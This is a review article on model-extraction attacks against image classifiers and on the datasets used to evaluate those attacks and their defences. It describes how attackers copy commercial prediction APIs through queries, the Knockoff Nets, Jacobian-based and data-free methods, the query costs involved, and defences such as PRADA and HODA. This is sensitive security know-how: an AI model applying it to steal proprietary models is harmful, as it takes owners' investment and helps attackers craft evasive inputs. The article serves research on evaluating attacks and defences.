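# How the choice of dataset affects the evaluation of model-extraction attacks and defences

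## How a model is copied through queries, and how success is measured

A model-extraction attack, also called model stealing, builds a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. The attacker doesn't have the model's files but, like any customer, can send an input, such as a photograph, to an online service and read the prediction it returns. Many companies sell such access by the query. With enough answers, an attacker can assemble a training set and train a second model that behaves much like the first. Researchers call the original the target model (also the "victim" or "oracle") and the copy the substitute model (also the "surrogate", "clone" or "knockoff").

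The largest share of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, gathered 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers. An extraction experiment of this kind uses two datasets. The target dataset holds the labelled images that define the target model's task, and researchers test the copy on it. The query dataset holds the inputs that the attacker sends to the target model. The choice of each dataset affects how well an attack appears to work and how much a defence appears to help.

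### The attack step by step

The attacker chooses inputs, sends them to the target model, records the answers and trains a substitute on the input-answer pairs. In research, the experimenter then tests the substitute.

The recorded answers vary in how much information they hold. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes services that return only the most likely class, that class with a confidence score, the top few classes with their scores, the scores of all classes, or the raw numbers (logits) from which a network computes its scores. The scores of all classes are probabilities that add up to one. For a photograph of a wren, they might be 0.7 for wren, 0.2 for sparrow and small values for the other classes. The 0.2 gives information about how similar wrens and sparrows are, which the label "wren" alone does not.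 An attack that uses only the top class is called a label-only attack.

Training then works as it would with human labels, except that the target supplies them. Write f_k(x) for the probability that the target assigns to class k on input x, and g_k(x) for the substitute's probability. Training adjusts the substitute's weights to reduce the cross-entropy, averaged over all queries:

−Σ_k f_k(x) · log g_k(x)

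For a given answer from the target, the sum is smallest when the substitute's probabilities equal the target's. If the target returns only a label, f_k(x) is 1 for the reported class and 0 for every other, so the sum reduces to the negative logarithm of the substitute's probability for the reported class.

Attackers often start with a network already trained on other data. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) used one trained on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that this pretraining can strengthen an attack when the earlier training images resemble the target's, and that papers often don't report whether they used it.

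In the last step, the experimenter tests the substitute on images from the target dataset. The attacker has therefore trained the substitute on one distribution of images, and the experimenter scores it on another. *Isolation and Induction* (2023), a paper on defences, represents the two distributions separately and notes that they differ in practice because the attacker lacks the target's training data. Some experiments remove most of that difference by design. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) splits each dataset into 60% for training the target, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing, so the attacker's images come from the same source as the target's training images.

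### Where the attack came from, and why owners care

Learning theorists had long studied how to recover a function by querying its values. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then copied them using only the prediction interface.

The simplest case is logistic regression with two classes, a model with one weight per input feature plus a constant. Its confidence value is 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where w stands for the weights and β for the constant. Taking the log-odds of this value gives a linear equation in w and β, so an attacker needs about d + 1 queries to solve for everything when there are d features. Copying a digit classifier at Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying a BigML decision tree trained on German credit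 records took 1,150 queries. Both copies matched their targets on every input tested. When the confidence values were hidden, Tramèr and colleagues still matched the target on more than 99% of the input space for several types of model, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. To copy deep networks that classify photographs, attackers generally train a substitute instead of solving for the weights.

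Model owners worry about extraction mainly because a good model is expensive to build. Asokan's *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* lists the costs a thief avoids: gathering and labelling data, hiring people who know how to train on it, and computation. Theft can be cheap by comparison. Orekondy and colleagues spent about $30 on queries to a commercial face-analysis service and obtained a copy with 76 to 82% of the service's accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues add further motives. A copy lets the attacker avoid the per-query fee and may leak facts about sensitive training records, and a copy of a spam or malware filter helps the attacker find messages that get past the original.

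### Extraction accuracy and fidelity

Let a test set hold N images x_i with true labels y_i, and let f(x) and g(x) now stand for the top class from the target and from the substitute. Two measures are standard:

Extraction accuracy = (number of test images with g(x_i) = y_i) / N

Fidelity = (number of test images with g(x_i) = f(x_i)) / N

Extraction accuracy measures how well the copy's predictions match the true labels, while fidelity measures how well they match the target's predictions, including the wrong ones. Tramèr and colleagues used "extraction accuracy" for agreement with the target, which later papers call fidelity.

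For example, a target might label 80 of 100 test images correctly. One copy gets 72 of those 80 right, along with 16 of the 20 that the target gets wrong, and repeats the target's wrong label on the other four. Its extraction accuracy is 88%, higher than the target's, but its fidelity is only 76%. A second copy gets 77 of the 80 right, repeats 19 of the target's 20 mistakes and makes a different mistake on the last. Its extraction accuracy is 77% and its fidelity is 96%. A thief who wants a working classifier would prefer the first copy. Someone preparing adversarial examples (inputs with small alterations that cause a wrong prediction) would prefer the second because, as Jagielski and colleagues argue, more of the examples that fool a high-fidelity copy also fool the target.

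The gap between extraction accuracy and fidelity can never exceed the target's error rate, because on any image that the target labels correctly, matching the truth and matching the target are the same thing. How much the distinction matters therefore depends on the target dataset. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits, Jagielski and colleagues attacked a target with 97.36% accuracy, so the two scores could differ by at most 2.64 percentage points. Their best copy after 4,000 queries reached 97.07% extraction accuracy and 97.61% fidelity. On the indoor scenes that Orekondy and colleagues used, the target was right on only 74.9% of test images, so a copy's two scores could in principle differ by as much as 25.1 points.

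Fidelity also has a practical ceiling below 100%. Jagielski and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the exact training setup on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. When they varied the random starting weights and the order of the training data, agreement on test images was 93.4%. Fixing both raised it only to 93.7%. On images of uniformly random pixels, agreement fell to about 60%. A fidelity of 93% on Fashion-MNIST is therefore close to the best that training a substitute can achieve, but the ceiling may differ on other datasets.

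A copy's accuracy means little on its own, because it depends on the target's accuracy as well as on how well the target was copied. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, copied a handwritten-digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy, and their copy reached 81.20%. Orekondy and colleagues used random ImageNet queries to copy a classifier of 256 object categories with 78.8% accuracy, and their copy reached 75.4%. The object copy was less accurate than the digit copy but recovered more of its target's accuracy, 96% compared with about 86%.

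An extracted model can also be compared with one the attacker could have trained without the target. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a model trained on a billion Instagram images and counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the top five. Trained on a tenth of ImageNet, their larger network scored 83.50% with the public labels and 84.81% with the target's answers, so querying the target added 1.3 percentage points.

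### What data the attacker has

Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by the images the attacker has. If the target identifies bird species, original data are more pictures from the collection it was trained on. Problem-domain data show the same subject but come from a different source, such as bird photographs from holiday albums. Non-problem-domain data show other subjects, such as the cars, dogs and furniture in a general photograph collection. In a data-free attack, the attacker trains the substitute without real images and queries the target with synthetic ones, usually made by a generator network. Queries unlike anything in the target's training data are called out-of-distribution queries.

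These groups are not sharply separated. If an experimenter gives half of a training set to the target and half to the attacker, some papers would label the attacker's half original and others problem-domain; Oliynyk and colleagues count it as original. Some "data-free" attacks use a generator that was trained on real photographs before the attack began. The same pool can also belong to different groups for different targets. According to Orekondy and colleagues, ImageNet's categories cover 42% of the classes in the object dataset Caltech256 but only 1% of those in the bird dataset CUB200. Because the attacker's starting point matters so much, Oliynyk and colleagues hold that comparing two attacks is in principle meaningful only if both assume the same knowledge.

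### Two ways to choose queries

The KnockoffNet attack of Orekondy and colleagues sends natural images from a large public pool to the target model. The attacker does not need to know the target's architecture, its training data or what its output classes mean. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a later study of the attack, describes this adversary as weaker than those assumed in earlier work, although it receives the full list of probabilities for each query.

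The plain version picks images at random. An adaptive version uses the pool's own category labels and learns, query by query, which categories to draw from. It favours categories on which the target's top probability is much higher than the second, since high confidence may mean that the image resembles the training data. It can also reward variety in the predicted classes and favour images on which the substitute still disagrees with the target. With 60,000 random queries from either of two public pools, the substitutes reached 81–96% of the target's accuracy on four tasks.

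Jacobian-based augmentation, from Papernot and colleagues, needs far fewer real images. The attacker collects a small seed set, has the target label it, and trains a first, poor substitute. For each image x with label c, the attacker then computes how the substitute's score for c changes with every pixel. These derivatives make up one row of the substitute's Jacobian matrix, J_c(x). A new image comes from moving every pixel a small step λ in the direction that raises the score:

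x_new = x + λ · sgn(J_c(x))

The attacker adds the new images to the old, queries the target for their labels, retrains, and repeats. The set doubles each round, so n seeds grow to n · 2^r images after r rounds. With 150 seed digits, step size 0.1 and six rounds, the substitute's accuracy rose from 24.86% to the 81.20% mentioned above. With 100 seed digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, the accuracy ended at 67.00%. When the queries were random noise, the substitutes failed to learn.

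The two methods have different aims, so comparing them directly is somewhat unfair. Papernot and colleagues wanted a copy with decision boundaries similar enough to the original's for crafting adversarial examples, and said they had not designed the technique to maximise accuracy. It does poorly as a way to steal a model. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that its copies are much less accurate than those made by other attacks, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes its success as limited to small datasets. The 2023 paper also reports that KnockoffNet needs thousands of queries, while attacks that generate their own images need millions.

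### Defences, and the attacker who knows about them

Surveys by Asokan and by Zhao, Li and colleagues (*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, 2025) together cover four families of defence. A provider can alter the answers, for instance by distorting the probabilities so that the attacker trains on misleading data. It can inspect incoming queries and flag or refuse customers whose inputs look suspicious. It can make querying harder, for instance by requiring the customer's computer to solve a puzzle before each answer. Or it can identify copies afterwards, using a watermark planted in the model's behaviour or a fingerprint derived from it.

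Testing any of these defences only against an attacker who is unaware of it can badly overstate its value. Suppose a copy reaches 75% accuracy with no defence and 40% when the provider distorts the probabilities but leaves the top class unchanged (a label-preserving defence). The defence appears to reduce the copy's accuracy by 35 points. But an attacker who suspects distortion can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels, which the defence leaves unchanged. If that attack reaches 68%, the defence reduces accuracy by at most seven points. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence are called adaptive attacks. Another common kind tries to estimate the unaltered answers before training.

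Attackers can also adapt their data to a defence. A filter that rejects out-of-distribution queries may stop an attacker who sends ImageNet photographs to a bird classifier, but not one who sends pictures of birds. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore recommend estimating a defence's worst case with attackers who have strong knowledge, even though attacks are more alarming when weaker attackers succeed. An earlier survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), found that many defences can be fooled or work only under specific conditions.

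### The recurring target datasets

Nine target datasets recur in this research, some far more often than others. In the table, the sizes for MNIST and GTSRB come from Papernot and colleagues, those for SVHN and CIFAR-10 come from Jagielski and colleagues, and the last three rows give the splits of Orekondy and colleagues. The sizes for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100 are those of their standard releases.

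| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Image type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 60,000 | 28×28, greyscale |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags | 10 | 60,000 | 28×28, greyscale |
| SVHN | Digits from photographed house numbers | 10 | 73,257 | 32×32, colour |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 | Colour, varying size, often resized to 32×32 |
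| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 | 32×32, colour |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, objects and scenes | 100 | 50,000 | 32×32, colour |
| CUB200 | Bird species | 200 | about 6,000 | Colour photographs, varying size |
| Caltech256 | General objects | 256 | about 23,300 | Colour photographs, varying size |
| Indoor67 | Indoor scenes | 67 | about 14,300 | Colour photographs, varying size |

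The number of classes ranges from 10 to 256, which itself affects both attack and defence. The average number of training images per class varies even more, from about 7,300 in SVHN to about 30 in CUB200. Papers that use the same dataset may also split it differently. Papernot and colleagues, for example, trained their traffic-sign target on 35,000 of the 39,209 images and kept most of the rest for validation.

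The photograph datasets have so few images per class that it is hard to train a good classifier from scratch, so Orekondy and colleagues started their targets from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They started the copies from ImageNet weights too. On CUB200, Caltech256 and Indoor67, the target and copy therefore had a good deal in common before the attacker sent any queries.

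## Which datasets the research relies on

Some of the nine target datasets in the table above are used far more often than others. Oliynyk and colleagues counted how many of the 47 papers on image classifiers used each one to train a target model. They left out papers on side-channel attacks, which infer a model's properties from leaks such as power consumption or timing, and papers that measure only how many adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the target. They do not describe how they searched for papers, so the counts may miss some relevant papers.

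| Target dataset | Classes | Papers (of 47) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 38 | 81% |
| MNIST | 10 | 21 | 45% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 18 | 38% |
| SVHN | 10 | 15 | 32% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 13 | 28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8 | 17% |
| Caltech256 | 256 | 6 | 13% |
| CUB200 | 200 | 5 | 11% |
| Indoor67 | 67 | 1 | 2% |

The last three counts come from the survey's appendix, which lists each paper's datasets, but they include one correction. The appendix lists Indoor67 among the targets of *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, which used GTSRB instead. This error probably explains why the appendix shows only 12 papers with GTSRB.

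The surveyed papers used more than 20 target datasets, but 45 of the 47 used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The two exceptions are Knockoff Nets, by Orekondy and colleagues, and CloudLeak, a 2020 attack on commercial services.

Most papers use several datasets. The appendix lists one paper with a single target dataset, 16 with two, 10 with three, 15 with four, two with five and three with six. But a second dataset doesn't always add much variety. At least four of the 16 papers with two datasets paired CIFAR-10 with SVHN, which have the same image size and number of classes.

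Researchers also tend to use different networks with different datasets. Across the 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues found 17 experiments that trained ResNet34, a fairly deep network, on CIFAR-10, but only two that trained it on MNIST. They found five that trained LeNet, a much smaller network, on MNIST and none that trained it on CIFAR-10. When an attack does worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, the network may therefore be part of the reason, along with the harder images.

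### Why few attacks are comparable

Two attacks on CIFAR-10 may still start from very different positions. Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by three things the attacker may know:

- whether the substitute has the same architecture as the target or a different one (two options);
- whether the attacker has original, problem-domain, non-problem-domain or no real data (four options);
- whether the target returns labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction (three options).

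Multiplying the options gives 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 categories. The scheme leaves out the query budget and the measure of success, because an experimenter can vary the number of queries or report a second measure without redesigning the attack. It includes knowledge because changing what the attacker knows can defeat the purpose of an attack. A data-free attack, for example, is designed to work without real photographs, so a lower score than that of an attack with real data doesn't show that the method is worse.

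The largest category holds at most 11 of the 47 papers. It covers attackers who use a different architecture from the target model, have only non-problem-domain images and see only labels. The true count may be lower because two of the 11 papers don't make the architecture clear, and Oliynyk and colleagues placed such papers in every category that might fit. A quarter of the categories are empty, and more than half hold three papers or fewer. Attacks that use problem-domain data are the least developed, although Oliynyk and colleagues think this may be the most practical case for images.

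These counts involve some judgement. Few of the papers defined their attacker explicitly, and some defined one that their experiments never tested, so Oliynyk and colleagues reconstructed most of the assumptions from the experiments. They also left pretraining out of the scheme because only 18 papers report whether the substitute started from pretrained weights, and only seven report this for the target. Attackers in the same category may therefore start with quite different advantages.

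Within a category, accuracy and fidelity are comparable only on the same test images. A common dataset helps, but attacks can still differ in their target models and query limits. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, tabulates attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. One attack produced a copy with 68.99% accuracy from a target with 81.74%, while another produced a copy with 94.01% from a target with 95.94%. The first copy recovered about 84% of its target's accuracy and the second about 98%, so the difference in targets doesn't explain the whole gap. The first attack was also designed for a limited number of queries, but the table doesn't show how much of the remaining gap this explains.

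### Queries per training image

Most experiments in the 47 papers used fewer than 50,000 queries, and many used between 10,000 and 50,000. To put such numbers in proportion, Oliynyk and colleagues divide them by the size of the target's training set:

queries per training image = number of queries / number of images used to train the target

Most attacks that use real images send between 0.01 and 1 queries per image in the target model's training set. Oliynyk and colleagues put the ratio at 100 or more for data-free attacks, which send millions of queries. For example, an attack that sends 20 million queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier uses 400 for each of the 50,000 training images.

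The same query budget can be much larger relative to the training set on one dataset than on another. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021), a paper on detecting attackers, allowed 50,000 queries against every target. That is one query per training image on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, about two on Caltech256 and about eight on CUB200. These ratios leave out pretraining, however. The CUB200 classifier started from ImageNet weights, and if the roughly 1.2 million ImageNet images count as training data too, its ratio falls to about 0.04.

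### The datasets in defence papers

Papers on defences use much the same datasets. *PRADA* (2018) detects attacks from the distances between a customer's queries. The HODA detector of Sadeghzadeh and colleagues uses how early in training the target model settled on its answer to each query. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues make customers solve computational puzzles that get harder as their queries reveal more information.

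Two more recent defences change the model itself. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the target with a group of models trained to stay accurate while being hard to copy. *CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the target's internal representations and later tests whether a suspect model's representations share enough information with the target's to mark it as a copy.

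| Defence | Target datasets (classes) | Place in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| *PRADA* | MNIST (10), GTSRB (43) | Both in the main text |
| HODA, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (10), CIFAR-100 (100), CUB200 (200), Caltech256 (256) | All in the main text |
| Proof of work, Dziedzic and colleagues | MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (10 each) | Fashion-MNIST in the appendix |
| MISLEADER, Cheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (10), CIFAR-100 (100), MNIST (10) | Extraction results for MNIST in the appendix |
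| CREDIT, Shen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (10), CIFAR-100 (100), ENZYMES (6), PROTEINS (2) | Main results on recognising copies for CIFAR-10 only |

Four of the five defence papers used CIFAR-10, and only Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used a target with more than 100 classes. They compared HODA with two other detectors against four attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but tested only HODA, against one attack, on the photograph collections CUB200 and Caltech256. They ran the narrower test because earlier work had found Jacobian-based attacks very weak on larger images.

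All five papers report results on more than one dataset in their main text, but CREDIT's main text supports its central claim, that the method can tell copies from independently trained models, with results on CIFAR-10 alone. Shen and colleagues measured how much accuracy the protected model keeps on all four of their datasets, two of which contain graphs instead of images. Those accuracy results are not evidence that the method can identify copies on all four, because noise that leaves a graph classifier accurate may not make its copies recognisable.

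Surveys can narrow the evidence further. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* compares defences on a single CIFAR-10 target, using an experimental protocol from ModelGuard, a 2024 defence.

### Why researchers keep to the same datasets

Researchers need earlier results to compare a new method with, and these exist mainly for familiar datasets. *PRADA* used MNIST and GTSRB, as Papernot and colleagues had, to check the earlier observations under a different attacker. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* reused three of the four targets from Knockoff Nets and added CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Researchers also reuse experimental settings. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, for example, took their attacks and budget of 50,000 queries from earlier defence papers.

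The amount of computation required also affects the choice of dataset, especially for data-free attacks. When the target returned probabilities, Cheng and colleagues allowed 2 million queries on MNIST, 20 million on CIFAR-10 and 200 million on CIFAR-100. They tested each of eight conditions (no defence, six earlier defences and their own) with three substitute architectures and repeated each experiment five times. If every run used its full budget, the CIFAR-100 comparison took 8 × 3 × 5 × 200 million = 24 billion queries, ten times as many as on CIFAR-10.

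Dziedzic and colleagues report that, without the puzzles, a data-free attack took about four hours on MNIST and 89 hours on CIFAR-10. An attack that sent 30,000 natural images to the same CIFAR-10 classifier took about eight minutes.

The number of queries needed is therefore a weaker reason to avoid harder datasets when the attacker has real images, although larger photographs also make training slower. A harder dataset does not always need a much larger query budget either. Cheng and colleagues allowed 8 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 10 million on CIFAR-100 for a data-free attack that uses only labels.

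Available code reinforces the habit of reusing familiar datasets. Cheng and colleagues ran the attacks and all six earlier defences from their inventors' published code. Shen and colleagues found no official code for their eight baselines, so they rebuilt them from the papers' descriptions. A familiar dataset also helps to check a rebuilt method, because a score far from the published figure on the same data probably means that something has gone wrong.

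### The case for small shared benchmarks, and against

Shared datasets make it possible to compare attacks when rerunning them all would be impractical. Many papers on adversarial examples use the same datasets, so *SoK* (2024), a review of that field, can rely on the figures in the original papers without rerunning the attacks. It compares attacks only within a dataset.

Small datasets also let researchers vary other factors systematically. One study in the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues trained 16 target architectures on each of four small datasets, 64 combinations in all. Researchers who had to train every target on ImageNet would probably test far fewer combinations. Repeating runs also takes less compute on small datasets, and without repeated runs a difference of a few points between two defences may be due to chance.

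However, a method may work only on easy tasks. Oliynyk and colleagues note that attacks generally do better on MNIST than on GTSRB, SVHN or CIFAR-10, and that one attack using random-noise queries works on MNIST classifiers but fails on CIFAR-10. They also doubt that data-free attacks would be practical against models for detailed photographs, since these attacks already need so many queries for tiny images.

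The models most worth stealing are unlikely to resemble a digit classifier, because a company has little reason to protect a model that anyone can quickly train from a free dataset. Adversarial-example research has a larger common benchmark, ImageNet. *SoK* identifies ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as the most studied datasets among the attacks it reviews. In the appendix of Oliynyk and colleagues, ImageNet is a target dataset in only two of the 47 papers.

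The objection is strongest against relying on small datasets alone. New work still needs them for comparison with most published results, but it can add a harder dataset. HODA, a defence paper, fits both into its main text. For attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues similarly recommend using the datasets of the chosen baselines plus others of varying complexity.

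## How attack success changes with the target's task

The effect of the target's task is easiest to see when researchers run one attack against several targets. Because the targets differ in accuracy, several papers report the share recovered, which is the copy's accuracy divided by the target's. The share can exceed 100%, because a copy is sometimes more accurate than its target. It also makes copies look more successful on tasks with few classes, where guessing alone scores fairly well.

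### Knockoff Nets on four photograph tasks

Orekondy and colleagues attacked classifiers for Caltech256, CUB200, Indoor67 and Diabetic5. Diabetic5, which is not among the nine datasets listed earlier, contains about 35,000 retinal scans that clinicians graded from 0 (no diabetic eye disease) to 4 (the most severe form). The targets and the copies were all pretrained ResNet-34 networks, and the attacker used the same settings every time. The last column of the table gives a reference case in which the attacker queries the target with its own training images instead of 60,000 random ImageNet photographs.

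| Target dataset | Classes | Target accuracy | Copy's accuracy, ImageNet queries | Share recovered, ImageNet queries | Share recovered, target's own training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 78.8% | 75.4% | 96% | 105% |
| CUB200 | 200 | 76.5% | 68.0% | 89% | 92% |
| Indoor67 | 67 | 74.9% | 66.5% | 89% | 99% |
| Diabetic5 | 5 | 58.1% | 47.7% | 82% | 93% |

The attack did worst on Diabetic5, the task with the fewest classes, and its result there is even worse after correcting for random guessing. The test set holds 200 scans of each of the five grades, so guessing scores 20%. The copy recovered 27.7 of the target's 38.1 percentage points above that level, or 73%. On Caltech256, guessing scores about 0.4%, so the copy's share of the target's accuracy stays at 96% after the correction.

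Diabetic5 differs from the other three datasets in several ways. No ImageNet category matches any of its classes, and the last column suggests that the query images account for part of the shortfall. Its largest class also has 30 times as many scans as its smallest, according to Orekondy and colleagues. They gave the rare classes extra weight when training the target, which raised its accuracy by about eight points, but did not do so when training the copy.

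The adaptive version of the attack also failed on Diabetic5. This target was confident about every image, so the attacker could not use its confidence to choose which images to send. With ImageNet queries, adaptive selection lowered the copy's accuracy from 47.7% to 44.6%, while it added between 0.8 and 3.4 points on the other three datasets. An evaluation on only those three would have shown a consistent improvement.

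Later work narrowed the conditions under which Knockoff Nets does well. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* repeated the attack on five targets. According to a survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the copies performed well even with a different architecture from the target's, provided that both networks had started from pretrained weights. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), reviewing the same experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better*, note that targets trained from scratch were harder to copy. The attack remains a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two attacks.

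### Attacks without real photographs

The four photograph tasks differ in too many ways to show which difference matters. SVHN and CIFAR-10 are easier to compare, since both consist of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) used the same method to attack a model trained on each. The targets were ResNet-34 networks with 96.2% accuracy on SVHN and 95.5% on CIFAR-10, and each copy was a smaller ResNet-18.

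The generator network turns random numbers into an image, which the attacker gives to both the target and the copy. Training adjusts the copy to reduce the disagreement between the two, and adjusts the generator to increase it, so the generator keeps producing images on which the copy is still wrong. With v_i for the target's logit for class i and s_i for the copy's, the disagreement on one image is:

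Σ_i |v_i − s_i|

The target returns only probabilities, so the attacker has to estimate its logits by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of these logarithms over all classes. The estimate is close because the true logits average almost zero.

Training the generator also requires knowing how the target's answer would change if the image changed slightly. The attacker can't compute this from outside, so it queries a slightly shifted version of the image and measures the difference between the answers. These extra queries count towards the query budget. In the standard setting, about 71% of queries go to training the copy and the rest to training the generator.

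Truong and colleagues used 2 million queries to copy an SVHN model, and the copy reached 95.2% accuracy, or 99% of the target's. On CIFAR-10, 20 million queries gave a copy with 88.1% accuracy, or 92% of the target's, and 30 million gave 89.9%. The researchers chose the 2 million and 20 million query budgets themselves, so the results don't prove that CIFAR-10 needs exactly ten times as many queries. The CIFAR-10 copy passed 85% accuracy after about 10 million. Neither budget includes the queries an attacker would use to find good settings.

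The same pattern appeared in a simpler test, where the attacker sent only random inputs to the SVHN target and the copy still reached more than 84%. The earlier random-noise attack, which works on MNIST but fails on CIFAR-10, also fits this pattern. Truong and colleagues hypothesise that recognising digits is an easier task for a network to learn, but their only measure of difficulty was the success of the attack itself.

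The dataset also changes how attack methods compare with one another. Truong and colleagues tested two weakened versions of their method. One doesn't subtract the average, and the other measures disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common choice whose training signal fades as the copy approaches the target. They also rebuilt MAZE, a rival data-free attack.

| Attack | Copy's accuracy on SVHN, 2 million queries | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, 20 million queries |
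|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.2% | 88.1% |
| Without subtracting the average | 94.4% | 73.2% |
| With Kullback-Leibler divergence | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| MAZE, rebuilt | 91.1% | 45.6% |

The subtraction adds 14.9 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8 on SVHN, so a test on SVHN alone would make it look like a minor refinement. The ranking of the attacks also changes, with MAZE beating the Kullback-Leibler version by 6.4 points on SVHN but trailing it by 31.1 on CIFAR-10. MAZE's CIFAR-10 figure may be unfairly low, however, because its inventors reported a higher accuracy that Truong and colleagues could not reproduce without the original code.

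Later attacks reduced the number of queries needed to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. Oliynyk and colleagues list one data-free attack that reached 91.24% accuracy with 8 million queries and another that reached 94.02% with 20 million. Their own attack used 10,000 queries and only the target's predicted labels to produce a copy with 78.5% accuracy from a target with 93.61%. They made the query images with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on real photographs, so their attacker starts with much more knowledge of real images than Truong's did. They also attacked only CIFAR-10 classifiers, so their results don't show whether an SVHN classifier would still take fewer queries to copy with the newer method.

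### Measurements on hundreds of models

Researchers who propose an attack usually test it on a few targets they trained themselves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SecurityNet*, instead collected 910 image classifiers, trained on 42 datasets, whose weights were already public. Of these, 665 are "benchmark models" from sources such as software libraries, competitions and research outside security. Their makers generally aimed for high accuracy. The other 245 come from security research, mostly on adversarial examples. They found no public target models from papers on extraction.

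Zhang and colleagues attacked 389 benchmark models trained on five datasets. The attacker queried each target with half of its training images, received the probabilities for all classes and used them to train a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs. On average, the copies recovered 95% of the target's accuracy on SVHN, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on ImageNet. The ImageNet targets had an average accuracy of 73.1%, and their copies 36.3%. Copies of CUB200 classifiers were even less accurate, although those targets were about as accurate as the ImageNet ones. The attack worked best on datasets with few classes and many training images.

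SVHN and CIFAR-10 rank in the same order as in the data-free results, but the way the copies were trained probably contributed to the low shares. The CIFAR-10 targets had accuracies between about 92 and 97%, so a share of 80% means the copies were roughly 73 to 77% accurate after 25,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues reached about 85% with 20,000 queries, using labels alone and SimpleNet, a small network without pretraining.

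The two sets of results are even further apart on CUB200, a bird dataset. A model trained on it looks very hard to copy in Zhang and colleagues' study and fairly easy in Orekondy and colleagues' study. Half of the training set is about 15 photographs per species, which is very little for a network that starts from random weights. Orekondy and colleagues started from ImageNet weights and recovered 92% of the target's accuracy with the full training set of about 6,000 images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to this pretraining.

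Within each dataset, the more accurate benchmark models tended to be harder to copy. The correlation between the target's accuracy and the copy's was −0.60 on SVHN, −0.69 on CIFAR-10, −0.84 on ImageNet and −0.87 on CIFAR-100. For most ImageNet targets with more than 75% accuracy, the copy's accuracy was below 40%. The attack on RegNetY-320, a network with about 145 million weights, produced a copy with 25.6% accuracy. The more accurate models also differ from the weaker ones in architecture and size, so we can't conclude from these correlations that accuracy itself protects a model.

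The models from security research, by contrast, fell into two groups on CIFAR-10. In the more accurate group, better targets were again harder to copy, though the correlation was weaker, at −0.36. In the less accurate group, the correlation was +0.998, so almost every gain in the target's accuracy went with a gain in the copy's.

Zhang and colleagues infer the same positive relation from *ML-Doctor*, a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues that tested four kinds of attack, including extraction, on five architectures and four datasets. Extraction did worse on targets with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Because every target had 100% accuracy on its training images, a larger gap meant lower test accuracy.

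A likely reason for the reversal is that a copy of a poor classifier learns the classifier's mistakes, so the target's accuracy limits the copy's. With a very good classifier, the copy's own training is the limit. Many extraction experiments may use targets in the poorer range. The CIFAR-100 targets in well-known attack papers averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the public benchmark models. Researchers who train a target carelessly could therefore conclude that better models are easier to steal, but find the opposite on published models.

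### Target accuracy and fidelity

Oliynyk and colleagues concluded that better targets allow attacks with higher fidelity. They ran 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers: SimpleNet with 91.76% accuracy, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch with 93.61%, and a ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet weights with 97.14%. Each target returned only labels. When the attacker used the target's architecture and 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, fidelity was 90.61%, 93.50% and 96.84% respectively.

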